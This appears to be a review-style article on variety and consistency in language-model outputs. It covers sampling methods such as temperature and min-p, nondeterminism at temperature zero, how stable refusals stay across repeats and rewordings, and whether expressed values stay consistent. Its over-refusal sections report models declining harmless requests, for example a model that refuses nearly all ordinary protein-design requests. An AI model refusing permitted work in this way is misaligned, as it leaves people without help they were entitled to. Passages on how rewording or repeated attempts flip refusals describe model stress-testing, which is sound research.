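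*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise says that too little research has examined how to make AI safe without making it homogenising. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same data, but replace one copy's safety examples with an equal number of harmless ones. The replacements would have to come from the same source models, because the choice of source can itself change a model's variety. Researchers could then compare the variety and quality of the two copies' stories, and how reliably each copy refuses dangerous requests.

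## What sampling settings can and cannot control

Retraining a model to restore its variety requires access to its weights, but many users can change how the software draws tokens. The usual advice is to raise the temperature for creative work and lower it when accuracy matters. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial guides recommend a low temperature for analysis and one close to 1 for creative tasks. *STARK* (2025) applies the same advice to a team of AI agents, using a high temperature for its planning agent and a low one for its coding agent. Users of some recent Claude models cannot adjust the temperature in this way.

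### Temperature and creativity

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 with the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five stories from a pool of 31. They judged novelty by comparing each story with the one the model wrote under greedy decoding.

On a five-point scale, novelty rose by about 0.31 points for each unit of temperature, and the difficulty of following the story rose by 0.24. Raising the temperature from nearly zero to 2 would therefore add about 0.6 points of novelty and about half a point of difficulty. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences fit together.

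Some of the gain in novelty was almost guaranteed, because at the lowest temperature the model could write only one story besides the greedy one. The study was also small, with one old model and at most five stories per temperature. Peeperkorn and colleagues limited every draw to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k sampling). Without that limit, the high-temperature stories would probably have been much harder to follow.

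*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity, which broadly means finding ideas that fit a task. Dong and Yakura exceeded the usual level of variety only at a temperature that produced some gibberish.

### How min-p sampling works

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, is meant to remove the unlikely tokens that cause gibberish at high temperatures without removing good alternatives. At each step, the software finds the probability of the most likely token, p_max, and multiplies it by a fixed fraction, p_base, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. It keeps every token i for which

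p_i ≥ p_base × p_max

It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from them.

Nguyen and colleagues give two examples at a temperature of 3. In the first, the text describes a rainbow as the result of "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model predicts "light" as the next word with near certainty. In the second, a story has reached "The battle that ensued", which could continue in many ways. The table shows some of the candidates.

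| Text so far | Next word | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 3 | At temperature 3 with min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | light | 98.3% | 34.4% | 80.9% |
| Rainbow | sunlight | 1.3% | 8.1% | 19.1% |
| Rainbow | water | 0.1% | 3.4% | Removed |
| Battle | was | 70.3% | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| Battle | lasted | 9.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Battle | seemed | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

With p_base at 0.1, the cutoff for the rainbow prompt is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. The cutoff for the battle prompt is 1.19%, which is low enough to keep even "seemed". Top-p sampling at 0.9 works badly for the rainbow prompt because it keeps so many unlikely words that the model would choose something other than "light" or "sunlight" more than half the time.

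Min-p becomes less strict as the temperature rises if the software applies the temperature before the cutoff. A token that is r times as likely as the top token at a temperature of 1 is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T, so it survives if r is at least p_base^T. With p_base at 0.1, the minimum r is 0.1 at a temperature of 1 but 0.001 at a temperature of 3. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a cutoff meant to avoid this dependence on temperature. Even at a temperature of 10, answers sampled with it won 52.8% of comparisons with greedy answers.

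### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the GSM8K maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But at a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p, so min-p mainly reduced the damage from a high temperature. On a set of difficult science questions at a temperature of 3, the model scored 0.5% with top-p and 24.6% with min-p, which is about the 25% that guessing among the four options would score.

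They also asked people to rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and used 54 of the responses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed these ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original paper had left out the third of them that covered sampling with temperature alone. The revised paper includes them. At a temperature of 1 and the settings that allowed more variety, the average quality score was 8.02 out of 10 for min-p, 7.96 for temperature alone and 7.67 for top-p.

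The original paper had also pooled all the settings into a single statistical test. In half of them, top-p used a value of 0.1, which allows so little choice that the stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded those settings and ran 12 separate tests on the rest. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. That test compared the quality of min-p with that of temperature alone, at a temperature of 3.

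The reanalysis does not prove the methods are equally good, because the correction is strict and a sample of about 50 raters could easily miss a small difference. All the raters also saw the same three stories for each setting, so their scores may reflect those stories as much as the sampling method.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study and concluded that it supported their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p beat the other methods only in settings where it scored lower than it did at lower temperatures. They also tested the methods on GSM8K at temperatures from 0 to 3, trying the same number of settings for each method to find its best ones. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, although it did better for 2 of 12 models when they changed the prompt format.

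Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each method at its best, and accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures. There is good reason to choose min-p when the temperature has to be high, but little to gain from it otherwise.

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear winner among the standard methods. On GSM8K, min-p and the older top-k method both scored 0.38 on a combined measure of accuracy and variety, while top-p scored 0.32.

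### Why drawing more samples adds little

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) argues that such cutoffs cannot recover much variety because the problem is in the model's probabilities. The paper measures validity, the chance that an answer is acceptable, and diversity, the effective number of acceptable answers the model gives divided by the number that exist. If a model named only four states, equally often, when asked for a random US state, its validity would be 1 and its diversity 0.08.

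One fault is poor order calibration, in which the model ranks some bad tokens above good ones. No cutoff can then keep all the good tokens without admitting bad ones. The other fault is poor shape calibration, in which the model gives a few good tokens nearly all the probability and the other good ones very little.

Poor shape calibration explains why extra samples add so little variety. Suppose a model asked to name a US state gives one state 90% of the time and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining 49. Twenty samples would contain about 3 different states on average, compared with about 17 if all 50 were equally likely. A hundred samples would contain only about 10, compared with about 43.

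Raising the temperature makes rare good answers more likely, but it also makes bad answers more likely, and there are far more of them. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one good token has a probability of 0.9, nine other good tokens have 0.01 each, and 10,000 bad tokens have one in a million each. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the combined probability of the nine rarer good tokens from 9% to about 18%, but it increases that of the bad tokens from 1% to about 43%.

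| Temperature | Favourite good token | Nine other good tokens | All bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how well models order real tokens. They took candidates from far down a model's ranking, had the model complete the text greedily from each one, and used a judge model to decide whether the result was acceptable. Good tokens appeared deep in the ranking, mixed with bad ones, and larger models ordered the tokens only slightly better.

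They then restricted the first two tokens of each answer to ones the judge had accepted. The average difference in meaning between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, with every method tuned to keep at least 80% of answers valid. The standard deviations were large (0.12 to 0.15), so this is only modest evidence of how much variety the cutoffs lose.

Models sometimes rank all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a US state, a cutoff set using the number of valid tokens, but not their identities, achieved full validity and full diversity. The valid tokens must therefore have ranked first, and the standard methods had failed because they misplaced the cutoff. On random digits, the same cutoff did not immediately achieve high diversity.

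Diversity losses also compound as an answer gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if an answer has m points with more than one good continuation, and almost every answer must be valid, temperature alone can achieve a diversity of at most about 2^−m. Ten such points would leave at most about 0.1% of the possible range. The proof assumes that good tokens always rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, which only approximates how real models behave.

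Their definition of diversity treats all acceptable answers as equally desirable. This suits random digits better than stories, which don't need to begin with every possible opening word equally often. Their argument applies only to methods that keep the top of a fixed ranking. A new prompt can change the ranking, so the argument does not rule out the gains that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues got by asking for originality.

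### Changing the temperature within an answer

Software could choose a temperature for each request or each token instead of using one for everything. Dhuliawala and colleagues added a small network to Llama 3 8B that picks from six temperatures between 0 and 1. They generated several answers at different temperatures, scored them, and trained the network to prefer the temperatures that produced the best ones. It learned to use low temperatures for maths and high ones for stories. It also chose 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau, and 1 for a request for a story about a bitter rivalry.

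The benefit was modest. On general requests, its answers won between 51% and 55% of comparisons with answers at each fixed temperature. On GSM8K it scored 81.6%, the same as greedy decoding, compared with 78.3% for a fixed temperature of 1.

A model that chose a temperature for every token was instructed to write stories in which each sentence began with "Ab". It used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others, so it had learned to use a lower temperature where the instruction left little choice. This is an easy case because the constraint always applied at the start of a sentence, whereas a fact can appear anywhere in a story.

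*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) also found that learning which temperature to use for each token worked better than the fixed strategies it tested. But neither result shows that software can recognise which words in an ordinary reply state facts.

The model's confidence alone cannot identify them. If two words have similar probabilities, they may be equally good ways to continue a story, or the model may not know which of two dates is correct. Troshin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict when a random choice would cause an error. They define the risk after the text x as

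risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here R(x) is 1 if continuing greedily from x leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. E[R(x, v)] is the average result when the software draws the next token v at random and then continues greedily. In one problem about the cost of sports clothes, the greedy choice of 20 for the price of the cleats led to the correct total of 115, while choosing 30 led to 105.

Selective sampling uses greedy decoding where a classifier predicts a high risk and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. With Llama 3.1 8B, its combined score for accuracy and variety was 0.42 on GSM8K, compared with 0.38 for min-p, and 0.30 on harder problems, compared with 0.25. A classifier trained on the harder problems also worked on a different set of maths questions.

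Selective sampling can separate risky steps from safe ones in maths, where software can check the final answer. Troshin and colleagues measure variety by counting different phrases, which doesn't show that the solutions used different ideas. They leave creative writing to future work. A historical novel would be harder, because someone would have to decide which details must be true and which the model may invent.

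### Why temperature zero can give different answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Computers store a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

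*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software often adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests.

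The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers can differ further.

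Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The company had put little effort into speeding it up, so these times probably overstate the unavoidable slowdown.

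Batching changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in every case the top token had been at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. At that rate, if changes were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of at least one.

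Calculating with more precise numbers also helps. In a separate test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the chosen token changed at 320 steps with one common 16-bit number format, at 45 with another, and at none with 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computing. They also trained small models to favour the top token more strongly. This cut the share of maths answers that batching altered from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

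A quick test can miss the effect of batch size on a model's answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt got the same answer in batches of 32 and 128 as it did when run alone, but a different answer in a batch of 8.

Tiny numerical differences can change a model's results as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of batch size and the number and type of processors. With 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. The competition has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

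Numerical differences also affect sampling at higher temperatures, so a fixed seed may not reproduce an answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences significantly affect token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but have almost no effect on those close to 0 or 1.

### One setting for phrasing, facts and decisions

A single temperature applies to every token, regardless of its role in the answer. Suppose that, in one reply, a model gives the correct daily limit for a medicine a probability of 0.99 and a wrong limit 0.01, and gives two equally good opening words 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of the opening words only slightly, to about 0.55 and 0.45, but raises the probability of the wrong limit from 0.01 to about 0.09. The higher temperature adds errors where the model was nearly certain and little variety where it was already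 undecided. It also makes other nearly certain decisions, such as refusals, less reliable.

Min-p sampling with p_base set to 0.1 would remove the wrong limit at a temperature of 1 but just fail to remove it at 2. Lowering the temperature makes the correct limit more reliable, but it also makes the opening word the same each time.

Perfect repeatability would not make a model less sensitive to wording either. A server with the Thinking Machines Lab fix always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but a reworded prompt can still produce a different answer. Riasat's gene-ranking test showed that repeat runs can agree perfectly even when a new version of the prompt changes most of the answer.

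## Whether refusals stay the same when a request is repeated or reworded

A model generates a refusal the same way as any other text, so random sampling, batching and rewording can all change it. But Larsen points out that safety testers typically send each harmful request once and assume that the reply shows how the model would always behave.

### Twenty trials of each request

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

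Larsen's stability index is the share of trials that agree with the most common label, which distinguishes occasional changes from even splits. One request for copyrighted material received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 trials, so its index was 0.55.

The table gives the share of requests that changed label across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
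|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The flips at temperature zero come partly from small numerical differences and partly from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies on all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge did not give all five replies the same label.

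Raising the temperature made the models' decisions less predictable, but it didn't simply make the models more compliant. Full answers were rarest at a temperature of 1, where they made up 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that some of the text had become too incoherent to be useful.

Many of the flips were between refusals and partial answers. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% when Larsen labeled replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers, but 11.4% when he counted partial answers as refusals. For 87% of model-request pairs, none of the 20 replies was a full answer.

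The labels are uncertain. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies from two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89% of them. In 940 of about 35,000 cases, Llama labelled the reply a refusal and Claude labelled it a full answer. Counting only the replies on which the judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the excluded replies were probably real borderline cases, so the drop does not measure only the judges' errors.

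Requests about some subjects were much less stable than others. The 112 requests about copyright had an average index of 0.57, and 89% of them scored below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for an unstable request. The 15 requests about self-harm averaged 0.99, and none was unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, and 15 requests is a small sample. About 100 copyright requests were unstable, and no model had more than about 125 unstable requests in total, so most of the unstable requests were probably for song lyrics and book passages rather than about weapons or violence. But 22% of the requests about hacking were also unstable.

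### Tests that ask only once

Larsen compared the labels of single Llama 3.1 8B replies with the most common label from five trials at the same temperature. The labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using the most common label from three replies raised the match rate at temperature 1 to 94.8%.

A single run can still give a good estimate of a model's overall refusal rate. Suppose a model always refuses 750 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses each of the other 250 with a probability of 0.8. Its average refusal rate is 95%, and the standard deviation between runs is only about 0.6 percentage points. But the model would fail to refuse about 50 requests in each run, and it would fail again on only about 10 of those in a second run. A developer who fixed only the 50 failures from one run would miss about 200 of the 250 requests that the model sometimes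 fails to refuse.

The most common label is also a poor standard for very dangerous requests. If a model refuses such a request 19 times out of 20, the most common label is a refusal, and a single test will usually miss the harmful answer. A stricter test counts the model as safe only if it never fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results this way for automated attackers that make repeated attempts, and describes Astra as more robust than earlier models. Those tests measure resistance to deliberate attack, not how often an ordinary user would get a different decision by asking again.

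### Newer and larger models

Larsen's models are small and now old. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, some of them newer, including Gemma 4 models and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature zero, the researchers sampled ten more replies at temperature 2. Between 84% and 98% of these replies were refusals, depending on the model. But 15% to 38% of the prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

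With an average preservation rate of 92%, about 57% of prompts would have had at least one lost refusal if all prompts had been equally unstable. The changes were probably concentrated on a minority of prompts, as in Larsen's study. Some of the responses counted as lost refusals were incoherent text rather than answers. A temperature of 2 is also far above normal use, and some of the refused prompts were harmless.

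Leading commercial models seem steadier at their default settings. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then resent each refused prompt four times, except those in the clearly harmful group. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the resent prompts drew both refusals and other replies.

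These figures may understate the instability. They exclude prompts that a model answered the first time but might have refused later, and they count only replies on which two judges agreed. They also do not cover clearly harmful requests, where a changed decision would matter most.

Jordan found much larger changes on 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which one is the least honest. Jordan chose questions that Claude Opus 5 refused at least once in four tries, so they were near that model's boundary between answering and refusing. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of the time when the question came first, but only 0.7% when it followed a neutral factual question on the same topic. All nine models tested answered less often after the neutral question, by an average of about 18 percentage points. A harmless earlier question is no obvious reason to refuse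 a later one. The test covers only one narrow type of question, but it shows that a model that decides consistently when a single prompt is repeated may not do so within a conversation.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made different decisions in only 6 of 703 matched trials. Some of this agreement may come from filters outside the models. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, every refusal from the Claude models came from a content filter. Such a filter could keep a product's refusals consistent even if the model's own decisions varied.

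In a smaller test, Weidener and colleagues changed the system prompt. Refusal rates varied across the versions by no more than 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for three other models. Those three had almost never refused under the original system prompt, so at least one new version must have made them refuse far more often. It probably gave them a new reason for caution. If so, the result is not evidence that paraphrasing alone changes how often they refuse.

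Developers mostly publish average rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of harmful requests in seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of cases without a system prompt, and in 99.53% with the one used on Claude.ai, which contains safety instructions. Because Anthropic pools the languages, these results don't show whether a request the model refuses in English would succeed in Hindi. They also don't show how often repeating a request would change the model's decision.

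Little published evidence shows how paraphrasing affects refusals in current frontier models. A good test would need requests at several levels of harm, checked paraphrases of each request, and repeated runs of every version. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a suitable set of 300 requests at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

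A model can consistently refuse harmful requests by refusing too much. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The six models in Jordan's test refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts of this kind, but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts. Current models evidently handle the older XSTest examples well, but a low refusal rate on them does not mean that over-refusal has disappeared.

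Individual words still affect whether some models refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing alarming words in harmful requests lowered the refusal rates of five Qwen 3.5 models by 8 to 20 percentage points. The effect was smallest in the largest model. However, the share of replies classified as harmful by a separate safety model rose by less than 3 points in every case.

How users describe themselves can also affect refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that, in tests, a claim of legal authority made small models more likely to refuse requests about criminal cases. Rewording the claim that the user was a lawyer barely changed how often a Llama model refused: 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with the other. The same kind of rewording raised refusals by another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57, so at least 23 of its decisions changed.

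Weidener and colleagues' prompts show that refusing consistently is different from refusing the right requests. The researchers asked for the same kinds of protein design for different targets. Some targets were ordinary human proteins. The "dual-use" targets were toxins or came from dangerous organisms, so the research could serve both medicine and weapons.

| Model | Refusals for ordinary human proteins | Refusals for dual-use targets | Difference in percentage points |
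|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

Kimi's decisions were steady mainly because it refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more ordinary requests than Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones, since Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Grok's result is more encouraging because it refused all 15 requests in the clearly harmful set on every trial without widespread over-refusal. The gap between a model's refusal rates on dual-use and ordinary requests is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because the dual-use prompts described legitimate research and a model could reasonably answer some of them.

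A model can get better at avoiding one kind of refusal error and worse at avoiding the other. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Whether a request is refused can depend more on the safeguards around a model than on the model itself. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The prompts were different, but Anthropic also ran its tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. After an August update, biology questions caused the system to switch to a weaker model about 85% less often, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

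### When the rule is unclear

Unstable refusals may show developers that a model has not clearly learned a rule, such as when copyright allows it to recite a poem. It can properly recite one from 1820 but perhaps not one from last year, and its training may include examples of both reciting and refusing. If it then refuses the same request about half the time, a developer who runs the request repeatedly can discover the problem and improve the rule. A user who asks once and gets a confident refusal cannot tell that the next attempt might succeed.

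Larsen's results do not prove that an unclear rule caused the instability. A small model that does not remember the requested lyrics may invent some, which makes it hard for a judge to decide whether the answer is full or partial. A researcher could test the unclear-rule explanation by adding a precise copyright rule to the system prompt and checking whether the flip rate falls.

Under such a rule, the model might provide old works in full, quote a line or two from recent ones, and summarise the rest. It could then settle most copyright requests using facts it can often know. Rules are less helpful when the right decision depends on a user's intentions, which the model cannot check.

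A partial answer is often better than a random choice between refusing and answering fully. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that had sometimes been refused and sometimes answered. When they were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 got an answer on all four trials. Jordan did not test paraphrases that still asked for the usable material, so rewording alone might account for some of the change. The result still suggests that models could reliably offer an explanation in response to such requests.

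Partial answers also need clear limits. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request and then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use, although the advice might protect someone who was going to inject anyway. Refusal rates can fail to capture this behaviour at all. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help with dual-use requests.

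OpenAI now scores whether a reply is safe instead of whether it is a refusal, so a model can give a useful partial answer. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. Any resulting difference between users comes from a deliberate policy that OpenAI can test and correct, as with its rules for teenagers.

A model treats users equally if it gives the same partial answer to an ordinary borderline request each time the request is repeated or reworded. It should still firmly refuse a request that could lead to catastrophe.

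## Whether expressed values stay the same across wordings

Developers who want a model's values to stay steady assume that it has values that could be steady. Some researchers interpret a model's answers as evidence of a lasting disposition, such as a tendency to put honesty ahead of kindness, while others interpret them as evidence of priorities that change with the wording of the prompt. If models have lasting dispositions, the priorities they show in one kind of test should predict their answers in another.

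*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have a lasting disposition. The researchers put 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. Individual answers varied between runs, so the researchers described each model's values as a distribution instead of a single point. Most models were further from every country than the two most different countries were from each other. Of 21 models examined more closely, 11 also varied less than the least varied country.

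A stable average is weak evidence of a lasting disposition, however, because the same 625 scenarios would produce the same average every time even if the wording of each scenario completely determined the answer. A stronger test would estimate a model's priorities from half of the scenarios and use them to predict its answers to the rest. The comparison with countries is also uneven, because it sets the variation in one model's answers against the variation between thousands of people.

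Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* that a model has many possible sets of priorities and that the context determines which one appears. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as security and tradition, and then asked 1,440 questions in which these values conflicted. Benevolence and tradition were more important in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while power and conformity were less important for nine.

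This result fits either interpretation. The questionnaire covers each value separately, while a conflict forces a choice between values. A person may rate honesty and kindness as equally important and still favor one when they conflict. The models also mostly changed in the same direction, which points more to a systematic difference between the two tests than to priorities made up for each prompt.

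The researchers also told models to argue for one side or the other. The expressed values shifted as instructed in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. But a model told to play a security official is following an instruction, and may still give its usual advice without an assigned role.

### Paraphrases, formats and languages

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran an early test of whether models express the same values when asked in different ways, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They measured whether answers agreed between paraphrases of a question, between related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese versions. Their dataset had about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics.

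An inconsistency score measured how much the probabilities a model gave to each answer varied between versions of a question. It was based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows as sets of probabilities move away from a common centre. A score of 0 means the probabilities were the same under every version. For yes-or-no questions, a model that switched completely between yes and no would score about 0.46.

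Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as human participants, or more so. Across related questions, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people (lower is more consistent). Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia.

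Some of the disagreement on euthanasia may be reasonable. As Moore and colleagues note, a person can object to something morally without wanting to ban it. The paraphrase results don't have this problem, because the researchers checked all the English paraphrases by hand and found only three that changed the meaning.

The comparison with people probably makes the models look better than it should. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every version gets a perfect score of 0, but a person who leans towards yes just as weakly has to pick an answer each time, and may say yes to one version and no to the next. This way of scoring may also help explain why base models scored as more consistent than post-trained ones, since a model with no clear opinion on anything would score well.

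### Longer answers, more options and earlier replies

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short answers with long ones in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions included 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status, which sets honesty against privacy. For the short answers, models chose one of two actions, and a value's rating rose when a model chose the action that value supported. For the long answers, models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important values first.

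The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Even among the long answers, the priorities in answers with 5 arguments often differed from those in answers with 10 or 20. Post-training improved consistency modestly. Answers were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology.

Weak correlations can also come from noisy measurements. Let r_s be the correlation between repeated measurements with short answers, and r_l the same for long answers. If the underlying priorities were identical and the errors were independent, the correlation between the two formats would still be only

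√(r_s × r_l)

With values of 0.8 and 0.5, it would be about 0.63. OLMo's long answers varied a lot between repeats, so some of its apparent disagreement between formats is probably noise. An argument's position is also only an indirect sign of its importance, even when the prompt asks for arguments ranked by importance.

The number of options also affects which values a model expresses. For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o. Each had six possible actions, one for each "moral foundation" in a well-known theory of moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models judged actions one at a time and also chose from sets of two, three or six. Nearly all of them favoured care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. But GPT-4o, the most consistent model, agreed with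 the sanctity action fairly often when judging it alone.

That is not necessarily a contradiction, because someone can find an action acceptable and still prefer five others. Llama 3 70B did the reverse, often choosing authority from several options but rejecting it when it was presented alone. Even this could be consistent if the model rated authority as the least bad of several poor options. A model would show clearer evidence of instability if it chose care over authority when given only those two, but authority over care once a third option was added.

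Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a personality questionnaire with 120 statements, such as "Worry about things". The models answered each statement either in a fresh conversation or with all their earlier answers visible. The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer under three versions of the questionnaire.

| Model | Paraphrased statements, fresh conversation | Paraphrased statements, earlier answers visible | Reordered options, fresh conversation | Reordered options, earlier answers visible |
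|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 85% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | 65% | 24% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 73% | 33% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 65% | 37% | 41% |

Earlier answers usually made models more consistent, though GPT-4-Turbo became less consistent when the researchers reworded the instructions. Earlier answers also changed the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

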